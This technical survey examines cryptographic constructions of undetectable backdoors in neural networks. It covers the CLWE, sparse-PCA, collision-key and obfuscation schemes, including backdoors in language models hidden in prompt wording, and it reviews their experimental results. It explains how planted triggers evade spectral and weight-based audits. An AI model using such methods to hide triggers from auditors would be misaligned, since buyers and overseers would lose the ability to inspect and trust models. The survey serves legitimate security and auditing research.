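Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that at least one of the two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. This assumption is attractive because it concerns the worst case. A detector that worked on randomly generated backdoored networks would lead to an algorithm for every lattice, including the hardest ones. By contrast, RSA encryption is secure only if randomly generated numbers are hard to factor, and a few exceptional hard numbers are not enough. Worst-case hardness means that Snoogle's random choices will not usually produce easy cases, at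 least once d is large enough.

The conversion from lattice problems to CLWE originally needed a quantum computer, even if the detector was a classical program. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a direct conversion from LWE to CLWE. Combined with an earlier classical conversion from lattice problems to LWE, it shows that a classical detector would give a classical algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Anyone who believes that classical computers can't solve those problems therefore has reason to believe that the backdoor is safe from classical auditors, whatever they think about quantum computers.

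### Why a spectral test sees nothing

Many practical detectors are spectral, meaning they compute how much a set of vectors varies in each direction and look for a direction that stands out. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed such a test in 2018, because poisoned training examples often leave an unusual direction in a network's internal representations. An auditor could run the same kind of test on the first-layer weights gᵢ, which have one very unusual direction.

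But their variance in that direction is almost exactly 1, as in any other direction. The bands follow the outline of the original bell curve, and the variance of the band centres plus the variance within each band adds up to nearly the original total. From the density above, the difference is roughly e^(−2π²γ²). For γ = 20 that is less than 10^(−3000), too small to detect from any collection of weights. Skewness, kurtosis and higher moments match those of the original bell curve about as closely, up to moments of order comparable to γ², which is at least proportional to d.

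An auditor who guessed the secret direction s would see the bands in a histogram of the ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ values. With unlimited time, the auditor could try a fine grid of directions until one showed bands, so this backdoor is not statistically undetectable. But the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

There is also evidence that doesn't depend on lattices. Bruna and colleagues point to earlier results on closely related problems for statistical query algorithms, which learn about data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. Spectral tests and many common learning methods more or less fit this description. These results show that such algorithms need more than polynomial effort to learn mixtures shaped like these, even when the components hardly overlap. Unlike the lattice argument, these lower bounds require no unproven assumption, but they cover only statistical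 query algorithms rather than every efficient method.

### Why one hidden layer, and why frozen

If Snoogle continued to train the first layer, an auditor still couldn't detect the backdoor, because training is an efficient procedure and can't make two kinds of weights distinguishable if no efficient procedure can tell them apart. But further training could break the trigger. With a key of length 20, moving a weight vector by only 0.025 in the secret direction changes its shift by half a cycle, which cancels the sign flip for that feature. Ordinary gradient descent could easily move the weights that far, so the bank could remove the backdoor by accident and never know it had been there. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues generally survives further training, but they leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can.

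Deeper networks pose a different problem. Reversing the sign of every feature reverses a weighted sum, but it doesn't generally reverse the output of a second hidden layer of ReLU units. The key would still change the network's internal values drastically, but Snoogle could no longer predict the answer.

### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for networks of ReLU units, mainly to show that the method doesn't depend on cosines. They only sketch the proof and say they did not try to optimise it. The honest network has random Gaussian first-layer weights gᵢ, computes the average of max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over all its units, and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ, which is the only parameter set by training.

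Snoogle draws the gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is slightly raised, from 1 to 1 + θ, in one secret direction ν, a unit vector with fewer than √D nonzero entries. Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA, after principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds λν to the input. The average output of a ReLU unit with a Gaussian input of standard deviation σ is about 0.4σ, so extra variance raises the average and pushes it over the threshold. The backdoor can turn −1 into +1 but not the reverse.

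The secret direction has unusual variance here, but a spectral test misses it because chance produces larger anomalies. In a network with as many hidden units as inputs, even weights without a backdoor vary about four times as much as expected in their most variable direction, so a planted variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out.

The proof of undetectability relies on the planted clique conjecture. A clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. In a random graph with 10,000 nodes, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is connected, the largest clique has about 20 nodes. If someone secretly picks a larger group and connects all its members, efficient algorithms can find it when it contains at least on the order of √n of the n nodes, which is about 100 here. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect that such a group exists if its size grows more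 slowly than √n. Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed in 2019 how to convert this problem into sparse PCA. The nodes in the clique become the few inputs whose weights are subtly related.

This is a weaker foundation than lattices because the conjecture concerns random graphs, not the worst case, and a known attack takes time n^(O(log n)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. An auditor with a lot of computing power would have a better chance here than against CLWE.

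### Whether the key is worth having

A backdoor can be undetectable without its key being useful. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the backdoor strength of the CLWE construction is below 1, so an outsider without the key can do better than the keyholder by using an efficient algorithm.

The classifier's formula shows how this can happen. If an outsider adds an arbitrary vector of length L to an input, each feature shifts by ⟨gᵢ, vector⟩ cycles, which is a Gaussian number with standard deviation L. The average correlation between a feature's old and new values is e^(−2π²L²), or 0.7% for L = ½ and about 3 in a billion for L = 1. A change of length 1 therefore scrambles the features almost completely and should reverse the classifier's answer about half the time. An outsider who can run the model needs only to try a few random changes and keep one that works. With d = 100, Snoogle's key has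 length 20 and touches 100 inputs, while the outsider can use a change of length 1 and may be able to put all of it into a single input.

Rescaling the inputs doesn't help Snoogle, since it shortens both changes by the same factor. A much shorter key would make the backdoor detectable. The proof requires γ, the length of the key, to be at least 2√d. If Snoogle cut it to ½, the hidden cloud would consist of a few widely spaced layers, and its variance in the secret direction would be about 1.14, which a spectral test could detect given enough features. In this construction, the layers are hard to detect because there are so many of them, and having that many requires a long key.

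This weakens the claim that planted triggers lie much closer to the original input than natural adversarial examples do. The √D in that comparison is only a rough upper limit on how far most inputs lie from the boundary between the classes. The boundary can be much closer, and with random cosine features it is. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers have natural adversarial examples, but they cite work suggesting that random-feature networks may resist attacks better than fully trained ones.

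It also limits what the construction shows about certifying robustness. The argument against certification requires an honest training method that produces classifiers without adversarial examples, at least out to the distance of the planted triggers, and Random Fourier Features with these settings doesn't do that. An honest classifier would already fail a robustness test at a distance of 20, so the test wouldn't have to distinguish it from a backdoored one.

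The undetectability proof still holds, and the key is still more convenient for Snoogle in some ways. It works on the first attempt, on nearly any input, and without access to the bank's model, while the outsider has to test his changes somewhere. It also reverses the score exactly, turning a confident denial into an equally confident approval, whereas a random change usually produces a score near zero. But backdoor strength measures the key's advantage over people who hold the model, and nobody has shown that the CLWE key gives that advantage.

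The ReLU version seems to have a similar weakness. With θ = 0.5, inputs of length 1 and a threshold of 1, the formula for the average output implies that Snoogle has to add a vector of length about 1.9 along its secret direction to cross the threshold. Almost any other vector of length 2.3 also works, because this simple classifier responds to little except the length of its input. An outsider who reads the weights can find the direction in which they happen to vary most. If there are as many hidden units as input coordinates, a shorter vector than Snoogle's, of length about 1.2, is enough in that direction. The key's remaining advantage is that it changes only a few coordinates of the input, while the outsider's vector changes nearly all of them.

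Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own 2026 construction so that they could prove a strength above 1.

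## Later proofs for deeper and pre-trained networks

The white-box backdoor of 2022 needs a network with a single hidden layer, and an outsider can do better than someone who holds its key. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid both problems with a key that lets its holder make two different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than push an input across a nearby boundary between two classes.

Suppose a company uses a network to match images, for instance to spot pictures it has banned. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two pictures match if their embeddings are close. With an ordinary backdoor, a tiny change to a banned picture moves its embedding a long way, so the company misses it. The changed picture is called a sensitivity-based adversarial example. With the new backdoor, a change that should move the embedding leaves it where it was, so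 the company gets a false match. This kind of input is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

Formally, two different inputs x and x′ are a δ-collision for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

A smaller δ means a better collision. Backdoor strength is the smallest δ that an efficient outsider can reach, divided by the δ that the key guarantees on every input.

### Three constraints on the network

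The theorem covers networks of many layers, as long as they meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. A has n columns and m rows, and m is much smaller than n, so the layer compresses n inputs into m numbers.
- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, which means that moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at least αr and at most βr, for some fixed positive α and β.
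- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first constraint is close to ordinary practice. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that random maps into fewer dimensions roughly preserve distances, and engineers use random Gaussian matrices to reduce the dimensions of data before processing it.

The second constraint keeps the later layers free of collisions that an outsider could find without the key. Ordinary ReLU units violate it because they output 0 for every negative input. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant such as 0.01, satisfy it. Each later layer must also have at least as many outputs as inputs, which excludes most classifiers because they map all inputs to a few answers. The bank's loan model is an extreme case, since any two approved applicants already collide, so a key that produces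 collisions would be useless to Snoogle's customers. Bogdanov and colleagues built an embedding model for this reason.

The third constraint makes collisions hard to find. If inputs could be any real numbers, an outsider could solve the equations Az = 0 for a nonzero z, which is routine when there are more unknowns than equations, and then add z to any input to get a collision. But such a z will almost never consist of whole numbers, and after rounding it no longer solves the equations.

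### Choosing the key before the weights

The first layer is linear, with weight matrix A, so adding a vector z to any input changes the layer's output by Az. If Az is nearly zero, the layer gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, whatever x is. Snoogle therefore wants a matrix A and a vector z of +1s and −1s for which Az is nearly zero, and it gets them by choosing z first.

If a first layer has four inputs and a single row of weights, a = (0.9, −0.4, 1.3, 0.2), and z = (1, −1, −1, 1), then ⟨a, z⟩ = 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.2. Subtracting 0.05z from a changes the weights to (0.85, −0.35, 1.35, 0.15), which makes ⟨a, z⟩ = 0. The layer then gives the same output, 3.55, for the input (3, 7, 2, 5) and for (4, 6, 1, 6), which is that input plus z.

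With n inputs, the correction to each weight is about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million inputs, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. Snoogle corrects each of the m rows using the same z. In the actual construction, each row keeps a tiny random remainder, because an honestly sampled Gaussian row would never balance exactly.

Going the other way, from A to z, is much harder. With one row, the task is to put a plus or a minus in front of each of n given numbers so that they add up to nearly zero. For 100 Gaussian numbers, the best of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices of signs leaves a total of around 10⁻²⁹. Fast methods leave far larger totals. With m rows, the same signs have to work for every row. In 2025 Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, together with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, had already tied this problem to lattices by showing that an efficient algorithm for finding even moderately good whole-number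 collisions in random Gaussian matrices would also solve worst-case lattice problems.

### Counting the possible keys

Snoogle's procedure doesn't produce Gaussian matrices with exactly the honest frequencies. Write N(A) for the number of sign patterns z that balance every row of A to within the chosen tolerance. A matrix with twice as many such patterns can arise in twice as many ways, so it comes up twice as often as it should. If ρ₀ is the honest density and ρ₁ the backdoored one,

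ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A) / E[N],

where E[N] is the average of N(A) over honest matrices. If every matrix had the same number of patterns, the two distributions would be identical, and no auditor could learn anything from the weights. How well the backdoor hides therefore depends on how much N(A) varies from one honest matrix to the next.

If q is the probability that a given pattern balances one random row, then the average number of patterns that balance all m rows is E[N] = 2ⁿqᵐ. A tighter tolerance gives better collisions but fewer of them. The useful limit is about √n · 2^(−n/m) per row, below which most honest matrices have no such patterns.

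The variation is small. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, near this limit,

E[N²] / E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/n) · log(n/m)),

apart from a term that vanishes quickly as m grows. The count N(A) therefore typically differs from its average by a fraction of roughly √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The total variation distance is half the average of |N(A)/E[N] − 1|, so it has the same order, and that is the bound on what any auditor can achieve.

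The count is stable because it adds up a huge number of patterns, most of which succeed or fail almost independently, much as the share of heads in many coin tosses stays close to half. Patterns that differ in only a few signs tend to succeed together, but such pairs are too rare to matter. Most of the remaining variation comes from pairs that are nearly unrelated, whose correlations are tiny but extremely numerous.

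The test that adds up the squares of the first-layer weights comes close to this bound, because each corrected row has lost almost all of its component along z, which on average accounts for 1/n of its squared length. For a colour photograph made of 150,528 numbers and a first layer that compresses it to 1,000, the squared weights should add up to about 150 million, and planting the key lowers the expected total by 1,000. But the total varies by about 17,000 from one honest network to the next, so an auditor with one network learns almost nothing. To become confident, the auditor would need a few thousand networks from the same seller, each with a fresh first layer.

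### How strong the key is

For a network that meets the constraints, the strength is at least about

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε)),

where ε can be any small positive number, and a constant factor is left out. The strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

In the photograph example, changing every number by +1 or −1 at random shifts each of the 1,000 first-layer outputs by about 388. The best fast algorithm known would find a change that shifts each by about 32, while someone with the key can find one that shifts them by around 10⁻⁴³. The proof doesn't rule out an outsider doing better than 32, but if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can get all the shifts much below 1 without the key.

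Depth reduces the key holder's advantage. Each layer of leaky ReLU units with the usual constant of 0.01 can divide the guaranteed strength by 100, but the exponential 2^(n/m) is easily large enough to make up for this. With a million inputs compressed to 1,000 numbers, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹, while 31 such layers would reduce the strength by a factor of 10⁶² if their weight matrices were otherwise perfectly behaved.

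Real computers can't achieve numbers like these, because the theorem allows as many digits of precision as the construction needs, while networks usually store each weight in 32 bits or fewer. In the photograph example, rounding the weights to 32 bits would by itself leave a shift of around 10⁻⁵ in each output. The key would still be perhaps a few million times better than anything an outsider is known to be able to find.

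The guarantee also requires the first layer to compress its input substantially. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate their backdoor on small clothing images with 784 pixels and a first layer that outputs 256 numbers. For these sizes, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and the denominator is more than 400, so the formula guarantees no advantage. In their tests on small matrices, they balance the rows far more exactly than the theorem permits, and the key then beats every search algorithm they try. But an honest matrix would almost never contain a key this good, so an auditor with unlimited time could find it and conclude that someone planted it. They think it plausible that every efficient auditor would still fail, but leave the proof to future work.

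One step in the strength proof depends on how the closeness of backdoored and honest matrices is measured. The lattice result applies to honest matrices, but an outsider attacks a backdoored one, and the two distributions differ by a few percent in the photograph example. An outsider who found collisions in 1% of backdoored networks might be exploiting that difference. To rule this out, Bogdanov and colleagues bound a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence D₂. If an event has probability p for backdoored matrices, it has probability at least p²/e^(D₂) for honest ones. Since D₂ is close to zero, a 1% success rate on backdoored matrices would imply a rate of at least about one in ten thousand on honest ones, which is still far too high if the lattice problems are hard.

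### Collisions in clean networks

Honest networks of this kind also contain collisions. The counting argument depends on this, because backdoored matrices resemble honest ones only if honest matrices have many balancing patterns of their own. If the tolerance makes q equal to 2 · 2^(−n/m), an honest matrix has 2ᵐ such patterns on average, or about 10³⁰ for m = 100. Any of these patterns would work as a key, although nobody knows what they are.

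Snoogle's network has practically the same number of collisions, but Snoogle knows one. Even an auditor with unlimited time who listed every pattern couldn't tell which one Snoogle had chosen, because each is equally likely given the matrix. Unlike the CLWE layers and the signature verifier, which are present in the weights, this backdoor consists mostly of Snoogle's knowledge, so there is hardly anything in the network to find.

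Every network with this design, honest or not, contains inputs that wrongly collide, so an auditor who reports that they exist has not shown that the network has a backdoor. The auditor would need to learn whether anyone knows such inputs, and the finished weights contain almost no information about that. The bank would do better to control where the random numbers come from. Because the first layer needs no training, the bank could easily draw the matrix itself and give it to the seller. If the lattice assumption holds, the seller would then be no more able to find a collision than anyone else.

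This protection works because the flaw lies in the architecture and becomes dangerous only when someone chooses the weights and the key together. It doesn't work for a network whose first layer the seller has trained, because the buyer can't supply the weights.

Like the CLWE key, z leaks to anyone who can compare an input with its altered version. It also proves that someone planted the backdoor, because no efficient algorithm could have found z in an honest network. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could therefore prove ownership of a network by revealing z, since anyone can check that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. This works only once. To prove ownership repeatedly, the trainer would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows z without disclosing it.

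The counting argument works only if z is chosen at random from all 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the change looks like noise spread over the whole input. Snoogle could add z many times over and still get a collision, as long as the values stay within range, but it couldn't decide in advance that one person's photograph should match another's. If it chose a meaningful pattern instead, an auditor who guessed the pattern could quickly check every row for balance.

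### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscating every network

Another construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation. It works for any architecture and lets the key holder choose the output, but it relies on the strange assumption that honest sellers also obfuscate their networks. Goldwasser and colleagues had seen two obstacles to using this kind of obfuscation: clean and backdoored classifiers compute different functions, and honest training doesn't produce obfuscated networks.

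Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, remove the second obstacle by assumption. In their setting, an honest seller trains a network by any method, rewrites it as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit, and turns the result back into a neural network. Apart from small rounding errors, the final network computes the same function as the original. A dishonest seller does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

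They deal with the first obstacle by using a pseudorandom generator. This program stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The dishonest seller picks a secret seed, runs the generator on it, and stores the output R in the circuit. For each input, the circuit runs the generator on some of the input's least significant bits. It switches to the seller's chosen answer only if the result equals R and the input carries a valid signature.

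The proof that this hides the backdoor goes through an intermediate circuit that nobody ships. Suppose the seeds have 128 bits, and suppose for a moment that R is a truly random string of 256 bits:

- The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that any seed at all produces R is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise the check never passes, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as the clean one. If the two circuits have the same size, which padding can arrange, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
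- Now replace the random R with the generator's output on the secret seed. The backdoor comes alive, but an efficient auditor who noticed the replacement would have told a pseudorandom string from a random one.

The clean network therefore looks like the network with the dead backdoor, which in turn looks like the network with the live backdoor. The clean network and the one with the live backdoor compute different functions, but no step requires obfuscation to hide a difference in function.

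Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an arbitrary hard puzzle wouldn't work in place of the generator. If a logical formula guarded the backdoor, only someone who knew how to satisfy it could get in. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves all such formulas, but a backdoor needs a single formula that defeats every efficient auditor, even one whose program happens to contain the solution. Cryptography generally needs problems whose typical random instances are hard, and nobody has shown that satisfying formulas is such a problem.

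The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as it does in the 2022 black-box construction. The seed alone wouldn't be enough, since a customer can read it from his altered input. Even an auditor who can see every weight can't detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties under natural training procedures.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where the trigger can make the model behave like an entirely different one. Text has no least significant bits where the seed and signature could go, so they have to be hidden in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. The theorem assumes that the seller has a way to do this.

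The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that an honest seller would obfuscate its network. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. The known methods remain far too slow for useful networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. Even with a fast method, the guarantee would apply only to buyers who accept obfuscated networks as normal. A seller may have good reason to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or personal data that someone could extract from the weights, but a buyer who accepts an obfuscated network has already given up most of what he could learn by reading the weights. A buyer who intends to inspect the network can refuse an obfuscated one, and the theorem then doesn't help Snoogle hide a backdoor.

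Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, leave out the obfuscation and build the cryptographic check directly into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Even someone who has all the weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, but the authors don't prove that an inspector would fail to notice the circuit.

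### Pre-trained networks and their noisy copies

Most downloaded networks have already been trained, with every weight adjusted. They therefore have no frozen random layer in which to hide a key, and there is no known distribution of honestly trained weights for a backdoor to imitate.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* makes up for this by creating a distribution around the trained network. It concerns image classifiers that end in one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Let w be the list of weights leading to one unit in such a layer. The proof compares

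- a clean reference, w + η, where η is random Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every direction, and
- a backdoored version, w + η + ξs, where s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries and ξ is a random number with variance σ².

All the altered units in a layer share the same secret direction s. A suitable trigger image pushes the network's internal values along s, and the extra terms add up to favour the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary images barely move these values along s, so the extra terms have little effect on how the network classifies them.

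The noise makes detecting the backdoor at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues used for their random ReLU networks. The problem is to tell whether a set of vectors is plain Gaussian or has extra variance in a sparse direction. Scaling the vectors by τ and adding them to the trained weights gives a noisy copy of the network if they are plain Gaussian and a backdoored network otherwise. An auditor who could tell the two networks apart could therefore solve sparse PCA. Knowing the original weights w doesn't help, because the reduction itself starts from them.

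The guarantee is weaker than those based on signatures or lattices. An efficient auditor's advantage is guaranteed to tend to zero as the layers get wider, but at no specified rate, because the planted clique conjecture behind the guarantee doesn't specify one. Sparse PCA also has known algorithms that take less than exponential time, which rules out a negligible advantage in the cryptographic sense.

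Altering several layers raises a further difficulty, because the secret direction in each layer depends on the random numbers ξ in the layer before, which links the layers. The researchers respond that an auditor would have to recover the earlier direction before using this link, and that doing so is as hard as sparse PCA. Their argument rules out the obvious way to exploit the link, but not every way, as a proof must. The difficulty doesn't arise when only the last layer is altered, as in two of the three architectures they tested.

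### Whether the noisy copy is the right comparison

The researchers anticipate the objection that no honest seller ships noisy copies. They define a classifier as clean if it does its task and has no planted trigger, so only its behaviour matters. If the noise is small enough, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original and is therefore also clean. A detector that flags the backdoored network must flag the noisy copy about as often, or it could be used to solve sparse PCA. It therefore either misses backdoors or flags clean networks.

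This shows that no efficient detector gives the right verdict on every possible network, but a company that screens downloads only needs a detector that is right about the networks people actually upload. If honest sellers don't add Gaussian noise to their last layers, a detector could flag any network that appears to have such noise, and its false alarms would fall on networks that hardly anyone publishes. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, though nobody has shown that one exists. The noise may be hard to notice when the auditor has never seen the original weights, and honest training also leaves plenty of irregularities. But the proof shows only that the backdoor is hard to distinguish from the noise, and gives no reason to think that the noise itself is hard to detect. If sellers routinely added such noise, perhaps to protect their training data, the noisy copies would be ordinary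 honest models and the theorem would apply to them directly.

The other proofs also compare backdoored networks with the output of a particular training procedure. Bogdanov and colleagues use one that people could run today, though few do. Kalavasis and colleagues use one that nobody can yet run on a useful network.

The proof that the noisy copy behaves like the original covers only inputs that the original network classifies with a comfortable margin, meaning that the winning class is well ahead of the runner-up. The researchers assume that nearly all ordinary images have such a margin, but an image with a trigger on it isn't ordinary, so the assumption doesn't guarantee a margin there. Showing that the noise leaves ordinary answers alone therefore doesn't prove that it can't create a backdoor. It would be surprising if random noise did create one, and when the researchers ran their triggers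 on the noisy copies, the copies responded about as often as the original networks did.

The numbers in their experiments are a more serious problem. For the theorem to apply, the ratio θ = σ²/τ², which compares the hidden signal with the noise, has to be small next to k√(log d / t), where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction and t is the number of altered units. For their ResNet-18 networks, a standard image architecture, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the threshold is about 17. They report a θ of at least 9,200 for these networks. They point out that θ doesn't grow faster than k across their architectures, which is compatible with the condition as d tends to infinity but doesn't put a network with 512 inputs inside the hard region.

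At that ratio, the noise moves each altered unit's weights by about 23τ, while the hidden signal typically moves them by 96τ or more along the secret direction. An auditor who had the original weights could subtract them and find that most of the ten changes point along nearly the same line. That is a routine calculation, and the theorem is supposed to cover auditors who know the original weights. An auditor without them has a weaker clue, since the backdoored ResNet-18 networks classify several percent fewer clean images correctly than their noisy copies do. An attacker could bring θ below the threshold, but that would cut the signal available to the trigger to roughly a twentieth or less, and the researchers don't report whether the backdoor would still work.

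## Experiments on backdoored networks that were built

The proofs describe what happens as networks grow, so they don't establish how a backdoor behaves in a network of a fixed size. Several groups have built backdoored networks and measured how often the triggers work, how much accuracy the networks lose, and whether existing detectors find the backdoors. All of these networks are small by current standards, and most classify images.

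### How often the triggers work

Collins and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of the cosine-feature network from 2022, with 64 input coordinates, 1,200 features and a secret that involved ten of the coordinates. Neither was a good classifier. The clean network classified 68.4% of test inputs correctly, and the backdoored one 68.8%. Adding the key to an input reversed the backdoored network's classification 86.9% of the time.

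The theory predicts that the key will work on nearly 100% of inputs. The shortfall came from a loose setting that let each feature's shift stray up to a tenth of a cycle from the half-integer that reverses a cosine. Across 1,200 features, errors of that size can outweigh the classifier's score. Tightening the limit to a thousandth of a cycle made the key work on more than 99.8% of inputs, and results were similar at all ten combinations of sizes tested.

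They also tried a fake key, which reversed 49% of the answers. They took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But the result also supports the calculation that a single random change reverses about half of the answers, so an outsider needs only a few tries to reverse one.

The networks in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* are closer to what people download. The paper combines three architectures (a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which uses the same kind of layers as language models) with three collections of small colour images: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers), and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The trigger is a fixed pattern that changes no colour value by more than 24 out of 255 and is meant to make the network assign any image to the attacker's chosen class. The table gives percentages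 averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the results after a defender has retrained the altered layers on 390 to 730 clean images for twenty passes.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before planting | Accuracy after planting | Trigger success | Same trigger on the clean network | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 | over 99 |
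| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 | 21.9 |
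| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 | 56.2 |

The abstract's claim of more than 93% success holds only for CIFAR-10. On traffic signs the average is between 61% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points from run to run, so some runs produced a poor backdoor. A seller wouldn't have to ship those networks. The researchers point out that an attacker can screen candidate triggers with little effort before altering the network.

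The clean-network column shows how much of the trigger's success comes from ordinary adversarial examples. Such examples are a bigger issue in a second experiment on image classifiers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) find a direction the network has already learned for telling two classes apart, instead of hiding a random one, and strengthen the network's response along it. They then search for a faint pattern that pushes images of one class towards the other.

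The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images in the backdoored networks, with an average of 93%. In the clean networks, the same triggers worked on 0% to 96% of images, with an average of 53%. For one pair of white blood cells, the backdoor raised the Vision Transformer's error rate on triggered images from 0% to 89%. For images of fatty tissue that the attacker wanted classified as background, the rate rose only from 96% to 100%, so the backdoor added little. These comparisons don't measure the backdoor's strength, because none includes an outsider who searches for his own trigger.

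### A key too good for the theorem

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their collision backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. A simple linear classifier applied to their network's embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the theorem's constraints on the network still allow useful learning. When they added an enlarged version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot, the new embedding was much closer to the original picture's embedding than another ankle boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within range, they first had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

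The theorem gives little assurance that this backdoor is hidden. Its bound on an auditor's advantage is proportional to √(m/n), and √(m/n) is about 0.57 when 784 pixels are compressed to 256 numbers. An auditor with an advantage of 0.57 would win the guessing game 79% of the time. The bound also contains a logarithmic factor that could push it above 1, in which case it would rule out nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact advantage at specific sizes to future work.

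The simple test of adding up the squared weights gives a lower limit on how well an auditor can detect the backdoor. If each weight has a variance of 1, the total for an honest first layer averages about 200,700, with a standard deviation of about 630. Planting the key lowers the total by 256 on average. An auditor who looks only at this total would therefore have an advantage of about 0.16 and guess right 58% of the time.

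Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard the key is to find. They planted keys in random matrices A with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then ran several search algorithms, including the best of 100 runs for each of two methods from earlier work. A good key z makes the length of Az small. With 10 rows, the planted key gave a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the best search gave 0.03. With 30 rows, the lengths were 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.13. The planted key made Az about 200 to 400 million times shorter than the best search did, which the researchers describe as a strength of roughly a billion.

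The statistical theorem doesn't cover keys this good, and a short calculation shows how far outside it they lie. In their scaling, a random sign pattern gives ten independent Gaussian totals, each with a variance of 1. The expected number of patterns for which the length of Az is at most r is therefore about

2¹⁰⁰ · r¹⁰ · 2.55 / (2π)⁵,

where 2.55 is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions. For r = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ this comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁷². The searches could also use zeros, but allowing them raises the expected number only to about 10⁻⁵³.

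By the same formula, the expected number reaches 1 at a length of about 0.002, so the best sign pattern in an honest matrix has roughly that length. A key covered by the theorem could be about that good, which would beat the best search by a factor of a little over ten. The factor of a billion applies only to keys outside the theorem.

A key can also be so good that a fast algorithm finds it. LLL, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, is certain to recover the key if nothing else in the matrix comes close to it. In tests with up to 50 columns, Bogdanov and colleagues found that LLL failed as long as the key's quality stayed below a limit that depended on the number of rows. Beyond 50 columns, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail whatever the key's quality. But LLL can run on exact whole numbers without rounding errors, so this expectation needs testing before anyone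 relies on it.

They also report that the rows of a backdoored matrix pass a normality test. This is weak evidence, because the test measures only the shape of each row's distribution (its skewness and kurtosis). Planting the key removes one component out of a hundred from each row, which hardly affects the shape. The backdoor is hidden in how the rows relate to z, which the test doesn't check.

### What planting costs

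Planting a backdoor takes very little computation. In the clothing network, it requires only subtracting a multiple of the same vector from each of 256 rows of weights. For the cosine-feature network, the simpler of Collins and colleagues' two sampling methods discards most of its draws, so it would need 10 to 100 million attempts to fill one first layer at the larger sizes with the stricter setting. They avoided this by deriving an exact formula that wastes no draws. With it, the first layer of their largest networks needs only about 150,000 random numbers, which a laptop can generate in a fraction of a second.

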